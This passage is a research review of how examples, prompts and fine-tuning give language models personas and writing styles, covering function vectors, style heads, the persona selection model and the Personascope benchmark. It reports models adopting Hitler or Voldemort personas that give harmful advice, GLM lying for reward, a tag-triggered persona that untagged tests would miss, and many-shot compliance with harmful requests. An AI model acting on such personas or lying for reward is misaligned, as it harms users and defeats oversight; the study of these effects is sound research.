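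Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, made larger changes, presenting seven relations, including opposites, synonyms and plurals, as open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. For the same relation, the vectors from open and multiple-choice questions were nearly orthogonal. In Llama 3.1 70B, the vectors grouped by question type instead of by relation, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 within each type.

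The researchers then gave the model a prompt that mixed two tasks, opposites and translation into French, and ended with "salty". Without steering, it gave the start of the French word for "salty" a probability of 49 percent and "sweet" only 2 percent. They then added the vector for opposites from each format:

| Source of the vector | Largest effect on the next token |
|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" rises by 56 percentage points |
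| Open questions in French | Beginnings of French words for "sweet" rise by 31 and 27 points |
| Multiple-choice questions in English | An opening bracket rises by 53 points |

In the last and strangest result, the vector carried over the bracket from multiple-choice answers like "(d)" but hardly any of the meaning. A likely reason is that the extraction method selects heads because they carry the relation, but keeps everything else in their output too.

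The model also has more abstract representations. Opiełka and colleagues searched for heads whose outputs stayed similar across formats when the relation was the same. Vectors from these heads favoured "sweet" in all three cases, by 35 to 54 points. These heads shared at most four of their top 20 with the earlier set. Their vectors could strengthen a task that the examples had already introduced, but could not start one on an empty prompt.

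*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) seems to contradict this. In all six models, function vectors taken from one prompt style and applied to another, for instance from natural wording to symbols, were as accurate as those used within one style, or slightly more accurate. The two results are compatible if rewording the template has little effect but changing the language or the form of the answer has a large one.

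A personality shown in one format may therefore be partly tied to that format. Suppose all the keeper's sample replies are short answers in English, and a visitor asks for the ferry times as a table or writes in French. The model might produce a polite table instead of a grumpy one. Someone who extracts a vector from the replies and adds it elsewhere may also carry over their format, making the chatbot curt and English-speaking when they only wanted it grumpy. If the replies remain in the prompt, the attention heads can read them again and form a new vector for the new format, much as models find opposites in both open and multiple-choice questions. It is still sensible to include sample replies in every format the chatbot will use and to test each format. This dependence on format also makes it harder to recognise a task or character from a single internal signal.

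### Heads that audio models inherit from text

Heads can also keep a role when developers turn a text model into an audio model. *Inherited Heads* (Das, 2026) tested three audio models that answer in text. Each heard six people speaking one after another for about half a minute and had to describe what one of them talked about. The models picked the right speaker on 6 to 16 percent of trials, slightly worse than guessing. When Das forced a hundred selected heads to attend to one speaker's part of the recording, the models described what that speaker talked about on 90.7 to 99.0 percent of trials.

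Das then chose the heads without using any audio. He took the text model underlying each audio model, or in one case a closely related model, and gave it six written passages with a question about one of them. He picked the hundred heads that best followed the passage the question was about. The heads in the same positions in the audio models steered them to the chosen speaker on 80.8 to 95.0 percent of trials. The text-based and audio-based selections shared 66 to 74 of their hundred heads, compared with about 20 expected by chance.

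The audio models thus seem to track speakers largely with heads inherited from the language model inside them. It is less certain that the inheritance itself matters, because a random two thirds of the hundred heads chosen on audio worked nearly as well as the shared ones, and better in one model. The intervention was also crude. In the model where Das measured it, only about a fifth of the extra attention to the chosen speaker came from the other speakers. The rest came from the prompt and from a token that normally receives spare attention.

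"Tracking speakers" is also a generous description. The written passages have no voices, so heads that do the same job in both models are probably tracking which part of the input the question is about, not what anyone sounds like. The experiment tested listening, not speech generation, so it gives no evidence that a speech generator uses these heads to keep a cloned voice consistent.

### From word pairs to characters

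The main function-vector studies all use tasks with answers of a word or two, so applying their findings to personas is an inference. The method is hard to use on personas because it scores a head by the probability of the right next token, and a grumpy reply has no single right next token. The yes-or-no statements that Bigelow and colleagues used would fit the method, but they don't test how a character talks.

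It is also unclear how function vectors could maintain a character throughout a long text. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) extracted function vectors at different points in a prompt and found that they tended to work only when taken from the colon just before an answer. Naming a capital city requires the vector only at that point, but a character has to be present in every sentence. The heads may form the signal again as the text goes on, or the character's earlier words may be enough to maintain the character. The word-pair experiments can't distinguish these possibilities.

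*Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test on personas. The researchers used system prompts, a developer's standing instructions to a chat model, to make Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B humorous, passionate, helpless, sycophantic, evil or prone to making things up. For each trait, they computed a steering direction from a trait prompt and a neutral one, and traced where in the network it arose. In each model, three heads in a single layer stood out for all six traits, and the researchers call these style modulation heads.

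Steering only these heads disrupted the text much less than the usual method of adding a direction to the layer's whole activation. With coherence at 80 or above, the highest average humour score in Qwen was 60.7 out of 100 when the researchers steered these heads, compared with 17.8 for the usual method. The researchers both strengthened and suppressed each of the six traits, and steering the three heads came first in 11 of 12 comparisons for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama. The three exceptions occurred when they tried to make Llama more evil, more sycophantic and more likely to make things up. The incoherence that Bas and Novak found in steered answers may therefore come partly from adding the direction in the wrong place.

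With a persona in Qwen's system prompt, Izawa and colleagues also set the outputs of the strongest heads in three layers to zero, one after another. The persona faded quickly, while coherence and general knowledge held up. Removing random heads had no such effect. This is good evidence that a few heads carry much of a persona's manner, but because the experiment removed heads from three layers, the three heads in the paper's headline are probably not the whole mechanism. In two larger models, the important heads were spread over several layers.

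But those personas came from instructions. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025), which found heads that pay unusual attention to particular identity words, also stated the identity in the prompt instead of showing it through examples. Since examples and instructions mostly engage different heads on word tasks, the keeper's twelve replies might work through different heads than the instruction "you are a grumpy lighthouse keeper" does. Izawa's and Davidson's teams both studied the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, so comparing the heads they found would be an easy first check.

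*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) studies personas with prompts that list first-person statements a character would make and ask the model for another. The researchers average the model's internal state over three lists of 128 statements to get a vector for each persona. They then treat the state after a shorter list as a mixture of these vectors, to see whether it moves towards the right persona as statements accumulate. The vectors are at least stable, since those built from two of the lists matched the third with an average score of 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. This suggests that the model contains a compact summary of a demonstrated character, as it does of a demonstrated word task. But the method measures the model's whole state at one point, so it can't identify which attention heads produce the summary.

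## How a few biographical facts produce a character, and how deep it goes

The statements that Bigelow and colleagues used were mostly opinions, so each one revealed something about the character's values. In February 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues published *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, which used facts that reveal almost nothing about values. They put short questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life into the context of Llama 3.3 70B without giving his name. The answers gave details such as his birthplace, daily habits and taste in music, and no single one was enough to identify him. With about six of these facts in the context, the model claimed to be Hitler half the time, and its answers on other subjects became noticeably worse.

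In "weird generalisation", a narrow set of examples changes a model's behaviour far outside the subject of those examples. Earlier researchers produced it by fine-tuning. One model they trained to use archaic bird names began answering other questions as if it were the 19th century, and gave the number of US states as 38. Berczi and colleagues asked whether examples in the context alone could do the same.

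### From facts to an identity

The researchers increased the number of facts from none to 32 and asked the model two sets of five questions at each step. The first set tested identity through the speaker's name, parents' names, and town and year of birth. The second covered topics the facts didn't mention, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, what it thought about men and women, and which historical figures it would invite to a dinner party.

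Each question followed the facts in a new conversation. With 20 repetitions, this gave 100 answers per set for each number of facts. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each identity answer matched Hitler and scored the other answers for alignment from 0 to 100, with high scores for the sort of answer a harmless, well-meaning assistant would give.

The facts left out the name, so the model had to infer whom they described and supply the rest from its training. The share of answers that matched Hitler rose along the S-shaped curve that the belief formula predicts, passing 50 percent at about six facts and coming close to 100 percent by 15. The six-fact threshold is approximate. With 100 answers, a measured rate of 50 percent is compatible with a true rate of about 40 to 60 percent, and all the answers came from the same five questions.

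### How much worse the other answers became

The alignment score fell as the model adopted the identity, but how far it fell depended on the questions and the number of facts.

| What the score covers | Without facts | With facts |
|---|---|---|
| The five main questions, around the change of identity | 92 | 53 |
| The same five questions with 32 facts | 92 | 20 to 30 |
| A broader set of 38 questions | 91 | 74 |
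| The questions in the broader set that test for misalignment | 91 | 68 |

The broader set of questions also covered daily life, science and ethics, and AI and society. The Hitler character made little difference to many of these answers, especially those about AI and society. The five main questions come from a test that researchers built to expose misalignment, and some of them are likely to draw out a dictator's opinions. The fall of 39 points therefore applies when someone asks the character about power or women. The fall of 17 points is probably a better estimate for an ordinary mix of questions.

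GPT-4.1 reacted differently from Llama. It identified itself as Hitler nearly as often, up to about 90 percent of the time, but its alignment score never fell below about 70. A model can evidently take on a person's name without taking on much of their character.

### Which characters the facts can bring out

Two other open models, Qwen3-Next 80B and GPT-OSS 120B, showed the same pattern as Llama but needed more facts, and GPT-OSS was the most resistant. Resistance also depends on the character. Berczi and colleagues tried examples from the Terminator films, in which the machine is a killer in 1984 and a protector in 1995. When the prompt gave the year as 1984, Llama answered like the killer about 30 percent of the time after 32 examples. GPT-4.1, which had been the steadier model with Hitler, did so 44 percent of the time after one example and levelled off at 70 to 79 percent with more examples.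 When the year was 1995, both models did so 2 to 8 percent of the time. Facts about American presidents produced answers related to the president 40 to 60 percent of the time.

Berczi and colleagues also tested three other datasets from the earlier work on fine-tuning, which covered German cities, Israeli dishes and archaic bird names. They gave the models up to 90 examples and saw essentially no change of persona. They explain this by saying that the examples must point to a coherent character whom the model already knows well from its training data. A list of dishes, unlike facts about a famous man's life, doesn't suggest anyone in particular.

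Sturgeon and colleagues used the same method on Llama 3.3 70B with their 15 historical characters, and their results support this explanation. They asked five identity questions and five open questions about the character's outlook, each five times, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the answers.

| Facts in the context | Answers with the right identity | Outlook score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5.3 |
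| 4 | 0.3% | 3.2 |
| 6 | 10.4% | 4.9 |
| 10 | 25.1% | 13.1 |
| 20 | 46.9% | 28.4 |
| 32 | 50.4% | 30.4 |

With six facts, the model adopted the right identity only one time in ten on average here, compared with half the time for Hitler. With 32 facts, it adopted the better-known characters 80 to 100 percent of the time and the most obscure ones never. Five of the 15 characters were types rather than individuals, such as a Renaissance adviser and a Victorian spiritualist. This probably lowers the average, since facts about a type don't identify a specific person.

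A page of biographical facts about the grumpy lighthouse keeper would therefore probably not be enough to make a model talk like him. He does not appear in the training data, so the facts cannot identify him. To imitate an invented character, a model needs examples or a description of how he speaks.

### Confining the character to tagged questions

Berczi and colleagues then made the character depend on a formatting tag. They mixed facts about Hitler with an equal number of ordinary assistant answers, such as a reply that an AI has no birthplace, and put the tag around only the Hitler facts. The model almost always identified itself as Hitler when a new question carried the tag, and stayed much closer to the normal assistant when it didn't. The pattern reversed when they tagged the ordinary answers instead, so the tag was controlling which character appeared.

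The model seems to have treated the examples for and against the Hitler character as evidence about two kinds of question. If it had combined them, equal numbers of each should have roughly cancelled out. This fits Opiełka and colleagues' finding that a model's internal summary of a task is partly tied to the task's format. Someone who tests such a prompt with untagged questions could therefore see a normal assistant and miss the Hitler character.

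Fine-tuning on tagged facts gave a similar result, but the confined character was then in the weights and did not depend on a prompt. Confinement through training can also fail. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), which studies how far a behaviour spreads beyond the setting where a model learned it, cites a 2026 report from OpenAI that a quirk developers had trained into one persona appeared throughout a deployed model.

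### The persona selection model

All this fits the theory that Marks and colleagues call the persona selection model. According to this theory, a language model often has to predict people in order to predict text. To continue a story in which a woman unknowingly asks a rival for a reference, for example, the model has to represent what each of them wants and knows. The initial training therefore gives the model a probability distribution over characters, which includes competing hypotheses about whether the assistant in a dialogue is helpful, rude or manipulative.

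Chat training then acts as evidence, raising the probability of the hypotheses that predict the approved answers and lowering that of the others. The result is still a distribution over characters, so the context can shift it again. On this account, a long prompt in which an assistant grants one harmful request after another gets the model to comply because it is overwhelming evidence that this assistant grants every request. The first assistants were also made through context. Marks and colleagues mention work from 2021 that turned a model without chat training into a simple assistant by placing fourteen helpful conversations before the user's question.

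Under this theory, the effect of an example depends on what sort of person would give that answer. Someone who slips security holes into a program unasked is more likely than most people to be malicious. This would explain emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code starts to express a wish to harm people. The wider change doesn't occur if the training prompts ask for insecure code, because the answers are then evidence only that the assistant follows instructions. Marks and colleagues compare the two cases to praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

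Some of the best evidence comes from models' activations. Researchers have found directions in them for traits such as evil and sycophancy, and training, system prompts and examples all move the activations along these directions. Another direction separates the assistant from characters less like it. This direction already exists before chat training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people. These findings suggest that training, system prompts and examples all draw on the same set of characters.

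The theory is hard to refute, however. Chat models sometimes contradict themselves on simple sums, and a string of near-nonsense can make them comply with requests they normally refuse. A plausible character wouldn't behave in either way. Marks and colleagues reply that the model is still portraying the assistant, but badly. That may be right, but the same reply could explain almost any strange behaviour.

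When researchers fine-tuned a model on the bird names, its answers moved to the 19th century, so the model evidently does associate the names with some kind of speaker. Yet ninety of them in a prompt had no such effect. The lack of a coherent persona in the training data can't explain this difference, because fine-tuning relies on the same training data. One possible explanation follows from the school play. A list of old bird names in a prompt looks like a request for more of them, so it is weak evidence about the speaker, whereas in fine-tuning there is no such request to account for the answers. If this speculation is right, a model treats examples in its context partly as a statement of what the user wants.

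### Playing a character or holding it

A reader of the Hitler experiments raised much the same objection. The reader put 15 of the facts into a single message to Llama 3.3 70B, followed by a question. In one reply, the model wrote that the user seemed to be assembling a profile of someone. In another, it described the probable views of "the individual in question" instead of speaking as him. The reader suspected that the model was following an implied instruction to play a part, and that the experiments therefore provided little evidence about persona selection.

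Berczi and colleagues conceded part of this. They had seen the same behaviour and agreed that the model often infers that the user wants a particular character, then infers which one. They call a character that comes from examples "largely role-play", but still regard it as a form of persona selection because many models take on the character's behaviour along with the name. They suggest that it may differ from fine-tuning in whether the model represents itself as acting. Their early results varied even within one method. Some first-person answers acknowledged the imitation, others described the character in the third person, and others showed no sign of imitation.

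Either way, an alignment score of 20 to 30 is just as bad for someone reading the output. The distinction matters more for predicting what the model will do. A model playing a part may stop when asked, keep its usual limits when a request becomes harmful, or continue to treat the character's false beliefs as false. Researchers can test each of these.

The persona selection model doesn't settle how deep the character goes, because Marks and colleagues leave open what lies behind the assistant. At one end of their range, the network is like a computer's operating system, with no aims of its own, and runs whichever character the evidence favours. At the other end, it is an alien agent that wears the assistant as a mask. Between these, the network might have a simple mechanism for switching characters, or one character might be playing another, in which case the Hitler in the experiment could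 be the ordinary assistant doing an impression.

*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* quotes and discusses a debate on a related point between the philosopher David Chalmers and Jack Lindsey, one of the theory's creators. Chalmers holds that Claude "realizes" the assistant rather than playing it, meaning roughly that the running system actually is the assistant. Lindsey asks why a model wouldn't also realize John F. Kennedy when it writes Kennedy's lines in a transcript. If the model is only playing Kennedy, the same may be true of the assistant.

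*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* answers that the two characters differ in how well they fit the facts. A model that thinks it is an AI assistant finds that users, files and programming tools behave as it expects. A model that thinks it is Kennedy could discover the mistake from its own output, since Kennedy couldn't write in dozens of languages. The essay predicts that it would be hard to keep a model trained on many programming tasks convinced that it was a president in the 1960s. A commenter objected that the essay conflates the network with the characters it portrays, and saw no need for a distinction that counts against characters other than the assistant. The prediction also matters little for short conversations, because a model that answers only five questions about ethics has few chances to notice that it isn't Hitler.

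Philosophers also disagree about what it means for a model to take on a persona. *Fictionalism about Personas* distinguishes three positions. Realists say the model has the persona's mental states, simulationists say it simulates the persona, and fictionalists, whom the paper supports, say the persona is a fictional character the model generates. The experiments here can't establish which position is right, but they can show how much of the model's behaviour a character changes.

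Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether a character changes what a model treats as true. They wrote false statements that the character would have believed, such as the claim by Darwin's contemporaries that light travels through an aether, and false statements on similar subjects that the character would have rejected. They then used a truth probe, a simple classifier that learns to distinguish true statements from false ones by the activations they produce. With 32 facts in the context, the probe rated the character's false beliefs as only slightly less false than the other false statements. Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character moved the beliefs by only 0.05 on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. In a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice, false statements in categories such as denial of historical atrocities moved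 by 0.28.

The researchers also made the model assert one of the character's false beliefs, then challenged it by saying that many experts disagreed. The fine-tuned characters stood by the belief 14.2 percent of the time, and characters created from facts or a description did so less often. Giving way isn't always out of character, since the training instructions for Darwin described him as modest and ready to admit uncertainty. But modesty can't be the main explanation, because the same fine-tuned characters defended true statements from their period 64.9 percent of the time. The model often withdrew the false belief while still speaking as the character.

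A more elaborate form of character training raised the rate to 62 percent, so a character can go deeper than this. The probe may respond to how plausible a statement sounds instead of whether the model treats it as true. But the two tests partly agree, since the model defended statements more often when the probe rated them closer to true.

### One villain, four methods

In June 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues released Personascope, a set of 30 test items that measure how deeply a model takes on a character. It produces two main scores between 0 and 1. The first, persona-adoption depth, measures how fully the model identifies as the character and whether it continues to do so under pressure. For example, one item asks the model to step out of any character and say who it really is.

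The second score, value drift, measures how far the character changes what the model will do. Five of its six parts concern refusals of harmful requests and answers to moral questions. The sixth checks whether the character claims knowledge it shouldn't have, by having the model write a short Python program and then asking whether its knowledge of Python has limits. One fine-tuned version of Lord Voldemort insisted that he must have mastered Python on his travels. Value drift counts only changes for the worse, so Marie Curie scores close to zero however fully a model adopts her.

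The researchers gave GPT-4.1 the character of Voldemort in four ways: 32 biographical examples, a two-sentence system prompt, plain fine-tuning, and fine-tuning that limited the character to tagged questions. All four versions identified themselves as Voldemort when asked who they were. The table also gives their responses to a question about how a leader could silence critical journalists.

| Method | Adoption depth | Value drift | Response about the journalists |
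|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the context | 0.48 | 0.09 | Refused |
| Tagged fine-tuning, with the tag present | 0.59 | 0.09 | Gave advice |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 | Gave advice |
| System prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 | Gave advice in Voldemort's voice |

The version from examples adopted the persona's name but little else. When the request became harmful, it dropped the persona and apologised like an ordinary assistant. This agrees with the earlier result in which GPT-4.1 claimed to be Hitler while its other answers stayed mostly acceptable. It also resembles the story experiments of Zhang and colleagues, in which the characters kept their identities but held back where the persona would have continued. The tagged version gave harmful advice here but had the same low average as the version from examples, so one answer isn't enough to judge a version by.

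The system prompt and the examples told the model different things, so the results don't show that examples are a weaker method than system prompts. The system prompt instructed GPT-4.1 to speak in Voldemort's voice and answer every question in character, while the examples only supplied facts about his life. When Berczi and colleagues shortened the prompt to "You are Lord Voldemort", adoption depth stayed high at 0.85 but value drift fell from 0.64 to 0.18. Three other wordings that kept the instruction to stay in character gave drift scores between 0.56 and 0.66. Most of the change in values therefore came from that instruction rather than the name. A fairer comparison would add the same instruction to the examples, or use examples that show Voldemort making cruel choices.

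The same caution applies to fine-tuning. A reader doubted that two sentences could match fine-tuning, because earlier work on character training had found large differences when users tried to break the character. In the experiments of Sturgeon and colleagues, the fine-tuning that beat a system prompt used answers in the character's own voice, which show his manner and opinions. The tagged Voldemort was instead trained on harmless facts, as the fine-tuned Hitlers had been in the earlier experiments. If the plain version was too, its lower score may reflect what the training left out rather than a limit of fine-tuning.

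No version of any model or character in Personascope had high value drift and low adoption depth. But nearly every version was an attempt to install a named character, so the researchers had little chance of finding a model whose values changed without its identity changing. The result is therefore weak evidence that a model's values change only after its identity does. Models with emergent misalignment do express harmful values without anyone having given them a name.

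The reverse combination, a new identity with the old values, was common. One example is Spiral, a mystical-sounding voice that a short prompt can bring out in GPT-4o. Spiral reached an adoption depth of 0.81, yet the model refused all 40 harmful requests and scored 96 and 94 out of 100 on two tests of its values. Another is Thor, a persona that had appeared spontaneously in models at the UK's AI Security Institute and described itself as exposing threats to AI. A model with this persona called itself Thor in all eight trials and also refused all 40 harmful requests.

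### Differences between models

The same system prompt for Voldemort produced an adoption depth of 0.99 in GPT-4.1 and 0.96 in Llama 3.3 70B, but only 0.35 in Claude Haiku 4.5. Examples barely changed Claude. It rarely refused to answer when asked who it was, so refusals don't explain this result. Instead, it more often answered as the assistant, and identified itself as Voldemort at a rate of 0.43, compared with 0.95 for GPT-4.1. Berczi and colleagues think Anthropic's character and safety training is the likely reason. That is plausible, but a comparison of three models that differ in many other ways can't confirm it.

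Most models adopt milder identities when prompted. In July 2026, *does distilling claude carry the persona with it* reported a follow-up that used Personascope on seven models, including newer ones such as Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2. One line in the system prompt gave each model the name of another company's AI. In 29 of the 38 combinations of model and name, the model accepted the new name at least 90 percent of the time, and it often changed its stated knowledge cutoff to match.

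Some behaviour changed as well, though not always because of the name. GLM told a lie that would earn it a reward in 63 to 69 percent of trials without a system prompt, and in 22 percent when the prompt called it Claude. Much of this drop was not specific to Claude, since a prompt that contained only the date lowered the rate to 43 percent, and any assistant identity, including GLM's own, lowered it to between 20 and 40 percent. Kimi K3 lied in about 1 percent of trials whatever it was called.

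The effect on censorship was clearer. GLM answered politically sensitive questions about China without censorship 17 percent of the time by default and 85 percent when answering as Claude. Telling GLM that it was made by a Western laboratory raised the figure to between 62 and 81 percent, so much of the increase came from what the name "Claude" implied about the developer.

GLM's writing style changed too, but it overshot. When answering as Claude, it used the phrase "I appreciate" in 61 percent of its answers, compared with 1 percent for the real Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same tests. A name or a few facts can only bring out the model's own version of a character, which may be a caricature.

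### How far to trust the scores

Personascope's scores come from small samples. Most combinations of model, character and method had eight samples per item, although the four Voldemorts had 32. The confidence intervals cover variation between samples but not the variation that would come from repeating a fine-tuning run.

GPT-4.1 also judged all the answers, including its own. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the four Voldemorts instead, the adoption scores changed by no more than 0.01. Value drift for the system prompt fell from 0.64 to 0.58, and the order of the methods stayed the same. The choice of judge therefore seems to matter little, at least for this character.

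The wording of the questions matters much more. In one probe, the researchers asked the tagged Voldemort to step out of character and describe itself, then checked whether it called itself a subordinate aide. The score was 0.80 with a leading question and 0.00 with an open one. The same change lowered the score from 0.94 to 0.55 on a test of whether Voldemort explained away things he couldn't know. The researchers now use the open questions for all their main results. Even so, the difference between 0.99 for the system prompt and 0.48 for the examples is much more reliable than the difference between 0.48 and 0.59.

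## Imitating a writing style from samples

Samples of someone's writing give a model more information about their style than a name does. They show the writer's format, such as greetings, headings and paragraph length, along with vocabulary, sentence length and tone. They also contain habits that readers seldom notice but help specialists recognise an author, such as how often the writer uses function words, the small grammatical words like "the" and "you". *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026), a benchmark for measures of written style, includes one measure that just counts uses of 390 function words and 69 phrases such as "instead of".

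Suppose a lighthouse keeper's logbook contains two sentences: "Fog again this morning, so the early boat never came, which nobody thought to tell me" and "New lamp's in, so I can't sleep for the glare, which the council calls progress." A model asked for an entry about gulls might write, "Gulls on the roof again. Can't hear myself think because of the racket. Typical." This copies the plain words, clipped opening, contraction and bad temper, but misses the sentence structure. The keeper states a fact, gives its consequence after "so" and adds a complaint after "which". "Gulls on the roof again, so I was up at four, which I'm told is healthy" would be closer. But two sentences are too few for either a reader or a model to tell whether this structure is a habit or a coincidence.

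### How researchers score an imitation

An attribution classifier is trained on texts by a fixed group of authors and predicts which of them most likely wrote a new text. A verification classifier takes two texts and predicts whether the same person wrote both. A style embedding turns each text into a vector, and texts by the same person should have vectors that are close together. The distance between two vectors is usually one minus their cosine similarity.

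In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested six embeddings on Amazon reviews and chose one called LUAR. Two reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average, compared with 0.371 for two reviews by different people. A threshold of 0.265 best separated the two groups, so they counted an imitation as successful if its distance from the samples was below that.

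All these measures can mistake topic for style. If someone reviews only cameras, a classifier can recognise their work by the cameras. Rivera Soto and colleagues tested how well embeddings separate pairs of texts by the same author from other pairs, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect separation scores 100. LUAR scored 87 when topic could help and 61 when it could not. CISR, an embedding trained on texts by the same author about different topics, fell only from 79 to 66. But CISR was much worse than LUAR at finding an author's other texts in a large collection, where topic is often a useful clue. Training an embedding to ignore content may also change it less than intended. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) found that six style embeddings, one of them designed to be independent of content, had very similar patterns of variation. This is only indirect evidence that they respond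 to the same features.

Human readers can judge the overall effect, but they look for different things. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked 28 writers from creative-writing programmes and 131 lay judges why they preferred one passage over another. The lay judges mostly mentioned flow, clarity and emotional impact, while the writers discussed narrative voice, imagery, syntax and the inner lives of characters. A lay reader could therefore prefer an imitation because it is easier to follow than the original author's writing.

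### Everyday authors

In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested how well six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, could imitate 400 ordinary authors of news articles, emails, forum posts and blogs. For each test, they summarised a real text that the model had not seen. They then gave the model the summary and five other randomly chosen texts by the same author, and asked it to write the piece in that author's style. Four of the models also wrote from the summary alone. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the better imitators.

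| Kind of text | Right author in top five, no samples | With five samples | Author's own texts | Verified as same author, no samples | With five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 88% | 92% | 95% | 94% | 97% |
| Emails | 29% | 60% | 80% | 86% | 96% |
| Forum posts | 19% | 36% | 90% | 53% | 66% |
| Blogs | 20% | 44% | 96% | 10% | 21% |

The samples contributed little to the high scores for news. The attribution classifier had the right journalist in its top five 88 percent of the time even when Gemini had seen none of that journalist's work. Journalists tend to cover their own subjects, so the summary was enough to identify them. The samples helped much more with emails, forum posts and blogs, but the imitations of forum posts and blogs remained far from the authors' own texts.

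The imitations did worse against GPTZero, an AI-writing detector. With five samples, it classified 54 percent of Gemini's emails as human, but only about 20 percent of its other texts. It classified fewer than 1 percent of GPT-4o's news articles, forum posts and blogs as human, though Wang and colleagues suspect that the detector is especially sensitive to GPT models.

The researchers tried two, four, six, eight and ten samples, and none of their measures changed much. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text made attribution worse, with the average falling from 69 to 36 percent for emails and from 44 to 22 percent for blogs. They think this happened because samples from a narrow range of topics show less of the author's variety. But a separate measure, based on explicit features such as word types and sentence structure, fell only from 72 to 70 percent for emails and stayed at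 83 percent for blogs. The two measures evidently capture different things, so whether an imitation is judged better or worse can depend on which one a researcher uses.

### Samples against fine-tuning

Literary authors are a different test because their styles are distinctive and the models were probably trained on their work. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 trained writers with three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The writers and models had to produce passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. The prompt contained 20 excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the passage should cover.

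The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, using everything the author had published. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o describe the content of each, and trained the copy to reconstruct the passage from its description. The trained writers and 516 general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. When judging style, they also saw the author's original passage.

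The paper reports odds ratios, which look more dramatic than the choices behind them. If readers choose the AI passage with probability $p$, the ratio divides its odds of winning by those of the human passage:

$$\mathrm{OR}=\frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

The trained writers' odds ratio of 8.16 for fine-tuned style therefore means they chose the AI passage about 74 percent of the time. The table shows the other ratios converted the same way.

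| Who judged, and what | AI chosen, samples in the prompt | AI chosen, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers, quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |

Fine-tuning the models reversed the trained writers' preference on both questions. When the models worked from samples, general readers had no clear preference on style (51 percent), but they agreed very little with one another. Their agreement was 0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.58 for the trained writers. General readers may therefore have been evenly split because they found the question hard rather than because the imitations were good.

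The comparison between the two methods is imperfect because the prompted passages came from three models and covered 50 authors, while the fine-tuned ones came from one model and covered 30. Still, the difference in results is probably too large for this mismatch to explain.

Fine-tuning used 583 times as many tokens as the prompts did, but the extra text may not explain its better imitations, since authors with more published text were not imitated better. Fine-tuning may instead have helped mainly by removing the default assistant's style. An AI detector flagged 97 percent of the prompted passages and only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones, and trained writers were less likely to choose prompted passages that the detector rated as more obviously AI. Clichés accounted for about 16 percent of that effect before fine-tuning and almost none afterwards, so most of the effect remains unexplained.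 Still, the results fit the idea that the samples contained enough information about the author but did not stop the models from writing like chatbots.

### Whether the gap has narrowed

Results from 2026 suggest that samples alone are still not enough for models to imitate a person's writing style. Gupta and Ishihara tested six models that were current in January, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.2. They picked the 100 Amazon reviewers with the most consistent styles, which should have made the task easier. They gave each model three reviews by one person and asked it to review a product from a category those reviews did not cover. Gemini passed the distance test 32.5 percent of the time, Claude 2.5 percent, and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5 percent. The other three models never passed.

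Gemini's lead came largely from copying. With a simple prompt, its reviews contained 743 sentences that matched the samples exactly. Telling it not to copy reduced this only to 690, although the same prompt cut Grok's matches from 38 to 2. Copying scores well on an embedding-based measure because a copied sentence is in the author's style. Reviewers also repeat themselves naturally. When the researchers compared one half of each reviewer's own reviews with the other half, they found 58 exact matches in total. Most of the models reused fewer phrases than the reviewers did, so they may have missed favourite expressions that a good imitation would include.

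The models' own styles also remained recognisable when they imitated other people's writing. A classifier that counted words and word pairs could tell the six models and the human reviewers apart with 87 percent accuracy.

*Weightless Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared putting writing samples in the prompt with fine-tuning, using two open models with 8 billion parameters each. The models wrote paper titles, news headlines and tweets for particular authors. The score measured how many words the output shared with what the author actually wrote, so it reflects content as well as style. Fine-tuning scored higher on both models, averaging 0.321 on Qwen3-8B and 0.259 on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.271 and 0.198 for five samples in the prompt.

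Their own method gets the effect of fine-tuning without changing the weights. At each position $s$ in the author's past writing, it computes how far the model's prediction missed the author's next word:

$$r_s=e_{s+1}-p_s$$

Here $p_s$ lists the model's probabilities for every possible next token, and $e_{s+1}$ is 1 for the token the author used and 0 for all others. If the model gave that token a 20 percent chance, the correction for it is +0.8, and the corrections for the other tokens are negative. The method then adds a weighted sum of these corrections to the model's scores for the token it is about to write:

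$$\Delta z_t=\eta\sum_s M_{t\leftarrow s}\,r_s$$

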